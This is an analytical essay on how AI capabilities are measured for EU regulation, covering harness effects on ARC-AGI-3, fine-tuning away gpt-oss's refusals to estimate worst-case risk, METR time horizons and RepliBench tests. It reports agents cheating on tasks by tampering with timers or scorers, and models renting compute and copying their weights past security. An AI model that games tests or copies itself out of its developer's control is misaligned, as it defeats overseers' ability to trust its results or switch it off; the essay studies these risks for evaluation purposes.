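OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued in July that the official harness understated what its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could do. After the Astra launch, TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that many people were comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two figures came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the increase was still very large, from 7.8 per cent for Sol to 62.7 per cent for Astra.

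Another objection is that scores may partly reflect how well a model reads the grid. A person sees a picture, while a model may receive a table of 4,096 numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) claims in its subtitle that perception, not planning, governs results on ARC-AGI-3. If so, part of the rise in scores could come from models getting better at reading grids, with no change in how well they learn. The foundation disagrees, citing a game on which Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent alone and 97.1 per cent with a harness from Duke University, even though the model received the same kind of input. But the harness let the model run programs on its record of the game, which could also have helped it read the grid, so I don't think this one game settles the matter.

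High scores may also reflect training on similar tasks, as is suspected with ARC-AGI-2. The foundation took more care this time to make the private games different from the public ones, and it tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard. But it can't see what companies train on, and it doesn't say in its account of Astra whether OpenAI had trained on similar games. With the Duke harness, Opus 4.6 still scored zero on another game, so preparing for some games doesn't necessarily help with others.

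Astra's performance probably reflects both learning during play and earlier practice on similar games. It could not have memorised the private games, so it must have worked out at least some of their rules as it played. Its notes fit this, since it invented a shorthand to record where objects were and which moves should come next. But practice on thousands of other grid games would make working out the rules easier, just as people who play many puzzle games learn new ones quickly. This is a real skill, but it may not carry over to an unfamiliar accounting system.

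One way to find out would be to keep the rules of the private games but change their appearance, for example by describing the scene in words or replacing the square grid with an irregular map. If people still did well but a model's score fell sharply, practice with the format would better explain its earlier score. The AI Office, unlike the foundation, can also require the provider to disclose whether it trained on games of this kind.

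### Learning through further training

Further training matters most when a company releases a model's weights for anyone to download. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers decides who may train the model and can withdraw a dangerous version. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can train the model on whatever they like, and the company can't withdraw it. Tests of the released version are therefore weak evidence of what the model could do after further training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that an assessment of such a release should include the changes a malicious user could feasibly make.

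*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss. The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then trained gpt-oss as this attacker might, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

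The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without harming its general ability. For biology, they then trained it with a web browser on specialist questions, including a set about finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 competition-style hacking puzzles and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

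Biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had learned and partly because it no longer refused to answer. On one set of free-response questions, the released model scored zero only because it declined to answer, while the retrained model did better than human experts. The retrained model was still worse than the experts at finding mistakes in procedures. It beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. The comparison mattered because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

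The training hardly helped with hacking. Scores on the professional puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the exercises that required breaking into a simulated network. Most failures came from poor time management, mistakes with tools and giving up on promising ideas too early, much more than from gaps in hacking knowledge. The model had already had a lot of general training in these skills.

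OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field even after this training, and the company released the model. OpenAI was assessing its own model, which it wanted to release. Wallace and colleagues are fairly open about the study's weaknesses. Their training sets were small, their scaffolds were simple, and they didn't put back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A determined attacker might therefore do better, especially with methods developed later. They also retrained only their own model, so gpt-oss looks more dangerous next to other open models than it would in a fair comparison, and the study can't rank models by how much they gain from training. A ranking would require retraining every model in the same way, which would be expensive.

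Their reassurance rests partly on the fact that other open models were nearly as capable. But they acknowledge that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one added very little.

### When does a modified model count as a new one?

If someone retrains a model, regulators also have to decide whether the result is still the same model, because the Act's duties apply to models and their providers. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) examine this question in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, another of the six studies for the Joint Research Centre. They consider only changes in behaviour but accept that other factors may matter.

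They don't count better prompts, scaffolds or tools as changes to the model, even if these improve its performance. The same goes for a chatbot that remembers what a user told it, since only its input has changed. On this view, a model that learns from examples or by playing a game remains the same model. Further training does change the model, as do techniques that shrink it or make it forget.

They propose two ways to measure how much the behaviour has changed. One uses the four-domain capability profile that Burden and colleagues suggested for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. Testers measure the profile before and after the modification and add up the differences. If two domains stay the same, one rises by 0.2 of a level and another by 0.5, the distance between the two versions is 0.7. If testers always compare with the original model, small modifications in the same direction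 accumulate, so a provider can't hide a large change by splitting it into steps.

The other method compares the two versions' answers question by question, using a measure called CAPA that corrects for chance agreement. Suppose both versions get 80 per cent of a set of four-option questions right and choose the same option on 90 per cent of them. Two unrelated models with those scores would agree on about 65 per cent: 64 per cent where both happen to be right (0.8 × 0.8), and a little over 1 per cent where both happen to pick the same wrong option (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3). In its simplest form, CAPA is then (0.90 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.71, where 1 means identical answers and 0 means no more agreement than between unrelated models. The two versions clearly behave differently even though their total scores are the same.

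Both methods require a lot of testing, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider signs that are easier to measure, such as the cost of the modification or the amount of computing and data used. These would be useful only if they predicted the change in behaviour, and they may not. Adding a skill is much harder than removing one, for example, so the same amount of computing can have very different effects. The researchers outline experiments to test whether the signs predict the change but don't carry them out. They also set no threshold for any of their measures, because they regard that as a decision for policymakers.

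The study favours the capability profile over the other direct method, on the grounds that breadth defines a general-purpose model. That is reasonable for the study's own question, but a profile could miss the kind of modification that OpenAI tested. The four domains leave out specialist knowledge, so a model retrained to help with biological weapons might have almost the same profile as before. A question-by-question comparison on a biology benchmark would be more likely to reveal the change, but a regulator would run one only if it already had a reason to test biology.

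## How is autonomy measured?

An agent that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game is acting without help, if only for a few minutes. In the Commission's preliminary view, a model's autonomy could decide whether it is designated, but people who study AI agents use "autonomy" in at least three ways.

### Three meanings of autonomy

Suppose a company uses a model to handle its invoices. The model's autonomy could be measured by how long and complicated an accounting task it can complete correctly without help. It could also be measured by how much the company lets the model do alone, such as whether it can pay a supplier without approval. A third measure could be whether the model has abilities that would help it escape the company's control, such as getting hold of money or copying itself to another computer.

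How much a model can do on its own and how much people let it do are separate questions. A bank might require a very capable model to ask before every payment, while a careless owner might leave a much weaker one running unattended all weekend.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, deal with the independence that people give an agent. They define five levels by the role that remains for the user:

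- Operator: the user directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- Collaborator: the user and the agent plan together and hand tasks back and forth.
- Consultant: the agent leads, but asks the user for advice and preferences.
- Approver: the agent works alone and asks only for consent, for instance before a risky step.
- Observer: the user can watch the agent and switch it off, but does not take part.

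"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" treats an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision that a developer can make separately from how capable the agent is. One developer could use a model at the collaborator level in a coding assistant, and another could use the same model at the observer level in a program that repairs faults overnight. The level therefore describes a product, and a regulator assigning a level to the model itself would first have to pick one of the products.

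Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, would limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. He prefers this to limiting run-time compute, which is hard to measure because agents can store results for later and share work with each other. Actions are easier to count because the agent can record its own. In the simplest version of his rule, if experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, regulators can allow T. But it is hard to decide what counts as one action, since an agent can write and start a program in a single step, and that program can then make ten thousand changes. Even with a good way of counting, the rule would restrict how people operate agents and wouldn't measure what a model can do.

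Point (e) of Annex XIII lists autonomy among the capabilities of the model. The length of tasks a model can finish unaided fits that wording, as do specific abilities such as self-replication, although testing either requires a scaffold. The permissions a deployer grants do not fit, even if they affect how much harm a product could do.

### From test results to a time horizon

The usual measure of unaided work is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

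The name "time horizon" causes a lot of confusion. A two-hour horizon refers to the difficulty of the tasks, measured by how long they take people, not to how long the model runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The calculation begins with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people from a second to 16 hours or more. Each task has to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complicated program does count as a long task if each repair reveals the next problem.

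METR then pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. Where no reliable times exist, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

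Next, the model attempts each task six times inside a scaffold that METR chose using a separate set of practice tasks. Reviewers look for cheating and check that the model didn't simply run out of tokens.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, the S-shaped kind that the Epoch index also uses, to the successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(β × log₂(t / h)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β describes how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is one half. Each doubling of t changes the logarithm by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from one hour to two.

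On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50 per cent success and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. These two values determine the whole curve. Success of 80 per cent means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. The longer horizon is 10.7 times the shorter, or 3.4 doublings. Dividing 1.39 by 3.4 gives a β of about 0.4 per doubling.

An eight-hour task is 480 minutes, or 0.73 doublings above the 50 per cent horizon, so the exponent in the formula is about 0.3 and the chance of success is about 43 per cent. The table gives other points on the same curve. METR published only the two horizons, and the other values are derived from them.

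| Human time for the task | Chance of success | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% | Derived |
| 27 minutes | 80% | Published |
| 1 hour | 71% | Derived |
| 289 minutes | 50% | Published |
| 8 hours | 43% | Derived |
| 40 hours | 22% | Derived |

The success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of nearly five hours would still fail almost three in ten one-hour tasks, and it would finish more than a fifth of the tasks that take a person a working week. Around the 50 per cent point, doubling the length of a task lowers the success rate by only about ten percentage points. This is awkward for a regulator, because an error of ten points in the measured success rate can double or halve the horizon.

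The 50 per cent success rate is also an average over tasks of very different difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. METR found that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How fast the horizon has grown

The original paper found that the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributed this mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with improved reasoning and use of tools. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, April 2026) listed METR's values as about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

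Growth has been faster since 2024, but the exact rate is uncertain. In January, METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, it grows about 17-fold in a year.

METR published its latest results on public models on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. That would be tenfold growth in a year, which is slower than the January estimate. Growth may have slowed, or the difference may come from the new tasks and from corrections METR made between the two estimates.

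Unlike a percentage score, a horizon has no maximum, but a threshold fixed in hours would still go out of date quickly. If the leading model's horizon doubles every four months, a threshold equal to that horizon today will be an eighth of the leading model's horizon in a year.

### Why the highest values are so uncertain

The curve needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and METR has had trouble finding enough hard ones. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of long tasks from 14 to 31. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new set as nearly saturated.

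METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is nearly four doublings above the bottom, which is about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. Lee quotes David Rein of METR as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but Lee points out that this jump could be a statistical artefact.

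METR put the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours and adds that only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. One more success or failure would therefore change the success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points. Since May 2026, METR's website has warned that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable when measured with these tasks.

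The November update added much longer tasks. Timing several experts on a task that takes a week or a month is very expensive, and Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. If every estimate were twice the true time, every horizon would double but the ranking of models would stay the same. It would be worse if experts overestimated only the longest tasks, because that would inflate the longest horizons and make recent progress look faster than it was.

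Even the measured times depend on who did the work. METR thinks they are probably too long because its contractors, like new hires or freelancers, lack the background that an existing employee would bring to each task. But METR also leaves out people who failed, and some of them would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded.

Statistical errors can also affect the results. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty on the slope of the fitted curve, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. That change is small compared with the confidence intervals but, like a refit of the Epoch index, it could move a model across a legal threshold without any new test of the model.

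### What if the model cheats?

Agents sometimes pass a test without doing the work. If the task is to make a program run faster, for instance, an agent might tamper with the timer. METR looks for such attempts with keyword searches, language models and manual checks, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the score.

The choice of how to score cheating strongly affected the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR assessed in June 2026. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours with cheating scored as failure, over 270 hours with cheating scored as success, and 71 hours under a treatment in between. The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, which is about four and a half doublings, or a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. Both of the higher values are far outside the range that METR considers reliable, and METR did not treat its results for the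 model as robust.

Scoring cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants working software, but it may understate the model's ability, because an attempt that took a shortcut doesn't show whether the model could have done the task properly. Scoring it as success is harder to defend, since an agent could then get credit for a week's work by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating raises the horizon if the model cheats mainly on tasks it can't otherwise do, because this removes what would have been failures.

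A regulator would do better to close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks, although a strong model may find another. It would also have to publish its scoring rule before testing, so that nobody could choose the rule that gave the answer they wanted. Reviewers will still disagree about some cases. For example, Metavert describes agents that lost marks for aiming at a score threshold stated in their instructions, which is hard to call cheating.

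### Is succeeding half the time good enough?

Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a measure based on 50 per cent success does not capture reliability, which he regards as the main weakness of generative AI. Accounting, for example, requires a much higher success rate.

If the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 holds at high success rates, the model's 289-minute horizon shrinks to just under two minutes at 95 per cent and to about seven seconds at 99 per cent. These are extrapolations, and METR has little data to check them with. METR says that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty ones could ruin the result. The 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates, and METR expects the same of horizons at higher success rates.

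Marcus is right that a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can work dependably for 16 hours. Whether a 50 per cent success rate is too low for a regulator depends on the danger. It is too low for a system that runs a payroll. But someone attacking a computer network may be able to retry easily, and three independent attempts with even odds give about an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. Retrying helps less than this when a model fails some tasks every time, as GPT-5 did.

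Naam also points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models that have nearly exhausted METR's tasks at a 50 per cent success rate still have room to improve at 80 per cent. He puts the 80 per cent time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours, well within the range where METR has tasks. A regulator that compared models at 80 per cent could therefore have kept using the existing tasks for longer.

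### Tidy tasks and human review

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin calls METR's tasks contrived, and he can quote METR's own paper in support. A computer scores every task, so each needs a definite answer. No task involves working with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. Witkin also considers METR's group of human testers too small and too closely connected to METR to represent programmers in general.

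In the original paper, METR rated tasks by how "messy" they were, meaning the extent to which they had the untidy features of ordinary work. No model succeeded at more than 30 per cent of the messier half, and Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents did worse on the messier ones. It also found that performance had improved at similar rates on the messier and cleaner tasks, which supports the trend but not using the horizon to predict what a model can do in an office.

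The tasks are also nearly all about computers. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used less detailed data to apply the method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential growth from very different starting points. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a model could have a horizon of ten hours in one kind of work and a few minutes in another.

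METR has also compared automatic grading with human judgement. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects. It passed the projects' automatic tests on 38 per cent of the tasks, but METR judged that none of its changes was ready to use without further work, often because documentation or proper tests were missing. The sample is small and the model is old, but the result agrees with METR's later study of software maintainers and SWE-bench Verified.

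### Results from real work

Since September 2026, AI companies have also published how often agents succeed at their employees' own tasks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours.

Naam, an investor and author, calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's results for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He finds that an 80 per cent horizon extrapolated from METR's data and the Epoch index is 33 times too long for OpenAI's tasks and 41 times too long for Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicts.

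Part of this gap comes from different ways of measuring time. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam accepts that an expert who knows the field might work up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume its own experienced researchers, a ten-hour task by METR's measure might be a one-hour task by OpenAI's. That could explain much of the 33-fold difference, but not all of it.

How slow the progress looks also depends on the success level. METR's formula gives a rough estimate if each of OpenAI's two time bands is treated as a single point at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale. The 50 per cent horizon comes out at about 51 minutes in March and 133 minutes in October, so it doubled roughly every five months. The 80 per cent horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. A curve through two points is crude, particularly for tasks shorter than either, but the result suggests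 that both sides may be partly right. Agents at OpenAI got much better at long tasks, while something other than length, such as unclear instructions, may have kept them from becoming dependable on short ones.

OpenAI also reports that success varied by type of task, from 79 per cent at monitoring training runs to 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users.

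Epoch AI tried something similar with tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard it expects of an employee. That standard reflects a single research organisation's idea of good work, but Epoch AI has little reason to make the leaders of its own index look bad.

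METR's November update partly addresses these criticisms by adding tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at the design task, however. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier was clearly below it. There are too few judgement tasks to calculate a trend, and the scores depend on the markers' opinions.

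### Measuring the work in money

METR has also proposed a measure that accounts for cost and doesn't depend on a pass or a fail. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better choice below that budget, and the person is the better choice above it.

METR measured AI models' expenditure horizons on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates to put the human cost of a 1 per cent speed-up at about $2,500, much of it spent on ideas that failed. Six AI models then worked on the same problem, each with up to $10,000 a run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1 and 1.5 per cent,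 while the apparent gains of two older models were noise.

An agent's expenditure horizon gives partial credit for partial progress and includes the cost of failed experiments. But the cost of the human work is very uncertain, and all the results come from one contest. The measure also changes with prices. If a provider halved what it charges, its model's expenditure horizon would normally rise, even though the model's capabilities hadn't changed. The measure is therefore more useful for predicting who will adopt agents than for deciding which model is most capable.

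### Could a model copy itself?

Some abilities matter more than the length of the tasks a model can complete. A model that could copy itself to other computers, pay for them and keep running might be impossible to switch off. Self-replication is on the Code of Practice's list of capabilities.

Testers can't safely let a model try to copy itself across the open internet, so they test the steps separately. *RepliBench* (2025), by Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, covers obtaining money and computing power, getting a copy of the model's weights out of its developer's systems, installing the copy on another machine, and keeping it running there. Given ten attempts at each task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in nine of the 20 on the hardest versions. It could rent computers from a cloud provider and copy weights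 past simple security. Models had more trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would survive for long.

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that the best models' success rate on its self-replication tests rose from under 5 per cent in 2023 to over 60 per cent in 2025. It warns that the tests took place in simplified, controlled settings, and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete all the steps in turn and avoid detection.

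A model that averages 60 per cent across the parts could therefore have a much lower chance of completing the whole. If there were four stages and it had an independent 60 per cent chance of passing each, it would pass all four about 13 per cent of the time. If it had to pass an identity check to rent a computer and couldn't, it would never complete the whole. But a model that could retry each stage without anyone noticing might do much better than 13 per cent, and a person who wanted it to escape could help with the stage it couldn't manage.

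The 2025 results also predate the strongest current models. Today's models would probably score higher, because most of the parts are software tasks and horizons on those have grown several-fold since then. A better test would join the stages into one long exercise on an isolated network, with realistic security and people looking for the intruder. It would cost far more than 20 groups of short tasks, but it would measure whether a model can recover when an early step goes wrong.

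## How much does the result depend on the tools a model is given?

A model can copy itself to another computer only if somebody has given it a way to run commands and use a network. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists "the tools it has access to" among the things to consider when judging a model's capabilities, but a model has no fixed set of tools. The same model may run without any in a chat window, search the web in a research product, and edit files and run code in a programming product. The companies that build these products choose the tools, and many of these companies had no part in developing the model.

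The phrase could refer to the tools the provider supplies at release. A provider could then make its model look weaker by selling it without tools, even if customers connected a browser the next day. Or it could refer to any tool the model can use once somebody supplies it. This reading is closer to how people use models, but the list of tools would be almost endless, so an assessor would have to pick a standard set and measure what each model achieves with it.

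### Where the model ends and the system begins

In their JRC study on categorising models, Burden and colleagues point out that a language model cannot be tested entirely on its own, because without an interface it is an "inert matrix" that nobody can give instructions to. They want the test protocol to specify the extra components in advance, keep them the same for every model, and explain how testers measure what those components contribute. The simplest way to measure this is to run the tests with and without the components. Burden and colleagues leave the choice of components to policymakers.

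In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) try to draw the boundary between the two. They compared definitions from academic papers and from more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, and found that few define a model clearly. Many of the definitions go back to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, whose publications between 2019 and 2024 gave the word "model" an increasingly broad meaning.

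The paper's own definition of a model is narrow, covering only the trained parameters and the architecture, which is the exact specification of how to compute with them. This includes the weights and any small adapter that a developer trains and attaches to them, but not the prompt, the settings or any database that the model searches. Safety filters are harder to classify. In one of the paper's tables, a filter can count as part of the model if it contains trained parameters, but the discussion of EU law treats output filters as system components.

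Under this definition, a browser or a calculator is never part of the model, and an AI agent is always a system. Point (e) therefore includes a property of systems in a list of a model's capabilities. Sun and colleagues advise lawmakers to extend a law's scope explicitly, rather than stretch a technical term, when the term is too narrow for the law's purpose. Point (e) arguably extends the scope in this way by naming tools.

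The glossary in the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) allows for several versions of the same model, including "versions with access to different tools". In comparisons between models, though, "model" means a single version. Scores with and without a browser therefore belong to different versions, and anyone comparing two models has to specify which versions they tested.

Skill at using a tool is partly in the model. A browser is outside the weights, but a developer can train a model to decide when to search and which results to trust, and this training changes the weights. A test with standard tools therefore measures something about the model, even if the model is defined narrowly as its weights.

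### What each addition does

Five additions account for much of the difference between a bare model and a working agent:

- Code execution lets a model calculate exactly and test its own work. In one trial on the ARC-AGI-3 games, ARC Prize used a harness called PRO-LONG, in which GPT-6 Astra could run programs. For a maze with guards, Astra wrote a route finder, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened.
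- Search gives a model facts that its training data lacked or that are too recent to be in it.
- File editing lets a model change a few lines of a program without writing out the whole file again, which saves text and avoids accidental changes.
- Memory keeps plans and discoveries available after the conversation has grown too long for the model to read all of it.
- A loop of planning and checking has the model carry out a step, look at the result and correct its mistakes. Some versions also hand parts of the work to other copies of the model.

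How much each of these additions helps depends on the others and on the task. A checking loop helps much more if the model can run its program and read the error message, and memory matters little on a task that takes two steps. Testers therefore can't measure the gain from each tool separately and add up the results.

### Measuring the gain in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a way to compare the benefit of such additions with that of training a larger model. They measure each addition by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without it.

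Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP scores 40 per cent on a test without a search engine and 55 per cent with one. If a model of the same kind would need to be trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP to score 55 per cent without the search engine, the compute-equivalent gain from the search engine is 5.

Davidson and colleagues worked from published results and ran no experiments of their own. One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3's training took 20 times as much computation, so they equate the gain from tools to a more than 20-fold increase in training computation. The table gives some of their other results.

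| Addition | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of use, compared with the plain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's five tools | Facts, mathematics and dates | Over 20 | The same |
| Web browser (WebGPT) | Question answering | Over 13 | The same |
| Retrieval of similar text | One test of predicting the next word | Over 43 | Up to 1.1 times |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | Many benchmarks | Over 9 | 10 times |
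| Agent with memory and subtasks (LATS) | HumanEval | Over 10 | About 80 times |
| Second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Mathematics | Over 26 | 200 times |

Most of the additions in the survey had a gain above 5. The figures in the table are lower bounds, because the published results often show only that a small model with the addition beat a larger model without it. The figures therefore can't establish that the browser helped less than the calculator and the tools grouped with it.

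The gains also apply only to particular tests. In the most extreme case, training a model to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 on tests of following instructions and none on many other language tasks. The results come from the papers that introduced each technique, and inventors tend to test a technique where they expect it to work. Toolformer and GPT-3 came from different developers, so part of Toolformer's advantage may not have come from its tools.

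Even with these reservations, the results point to a weakness in a threshold based on training compute. Training Toolformer to use its tools took about 0.1 per cent of the compute used for its original training. Adding the same percentage to a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would bring its total to only 5.005 × 10^24, about half the 10^25 FLOP at which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities. If the tools improved the model's results as much as a twentyfold increase in training compute, it would do as well on those tests as a model without tools trained with 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold.

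The survey is from 2023, so its numbers may not apply to current models. Developers now train models to reason in steps and use tools, so adding these abilities later may help less. But Davidson and colleagues found that such techniques often work only once a model is large enough, so a stronger model could gain more from a new technique.

### What changed between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent

More recent tests have measured the effect on scores. In July 2026 OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly on ARC-AGI-3, in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from its earlier moves and some brief notes. Once this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

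OpenAI ran the public games again, this time keeping the model's reasoning from one move to the next. When the record grew too long, it was replaced with a summary, which is called compaction. Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent. OpenAI sells access to both settings, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The same model played the same games in both runs, so exposure to the games in training is unlikely to explain the difference.

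ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, support OpenAI's explanation. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, Astra had to choose which notes to carry forward. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. These are Astra's results on the private games, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

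| Reasoning setting | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

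The two headline figures are Astra's best scores on each harness, at different reasoning settings. When the setting is the same, the gap is 36 points at maximum reasoning and about 80 at low. TNW points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the standard harness at maximum reasoning. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting.

The change of harness saved moves, and it also seems to have often let Astra finish games that it failed to finish without its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize reports that Astra solved 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting under both harnesses, counting public and private games together. If Astra played each of the 80 games once at each of six settings, there were 480 combinations, so it failed most of them under at least one harness. Given the adapter's scores on the private games, that was probably the standard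 harness in nearly every case.

ARC Prize treats the standard harness as the "apples-to-apples" comparison between companies and uses the adapter to test how well a model performs with features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both. In its launch announcement, OpenAI presented the 99.9 per cent as reaching the benchmark's ceiling and quoted ARC Prize's finding that Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. Both figures come from runs with the adapter.

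Neither harness let Astra search the web or run code, so an assessor who treated point (e) as a checklist of tools would have described both runs the same way. The assessor needs a description of the whole scaffold, including what it keeps, what it discards and when.

### One scaffold for every model, or the best for each?

An evaluator can test every model in the same scaffold or look for the scaffold that works best for each. A shared scaffold takes less work and makes the comparison more direct, but it understates what each model can do. Using the best scaffold for each model gives a better idea of the danger, but it takes skilled work on every model, and differences in the results may partly reflect how much effort the engineers put in.

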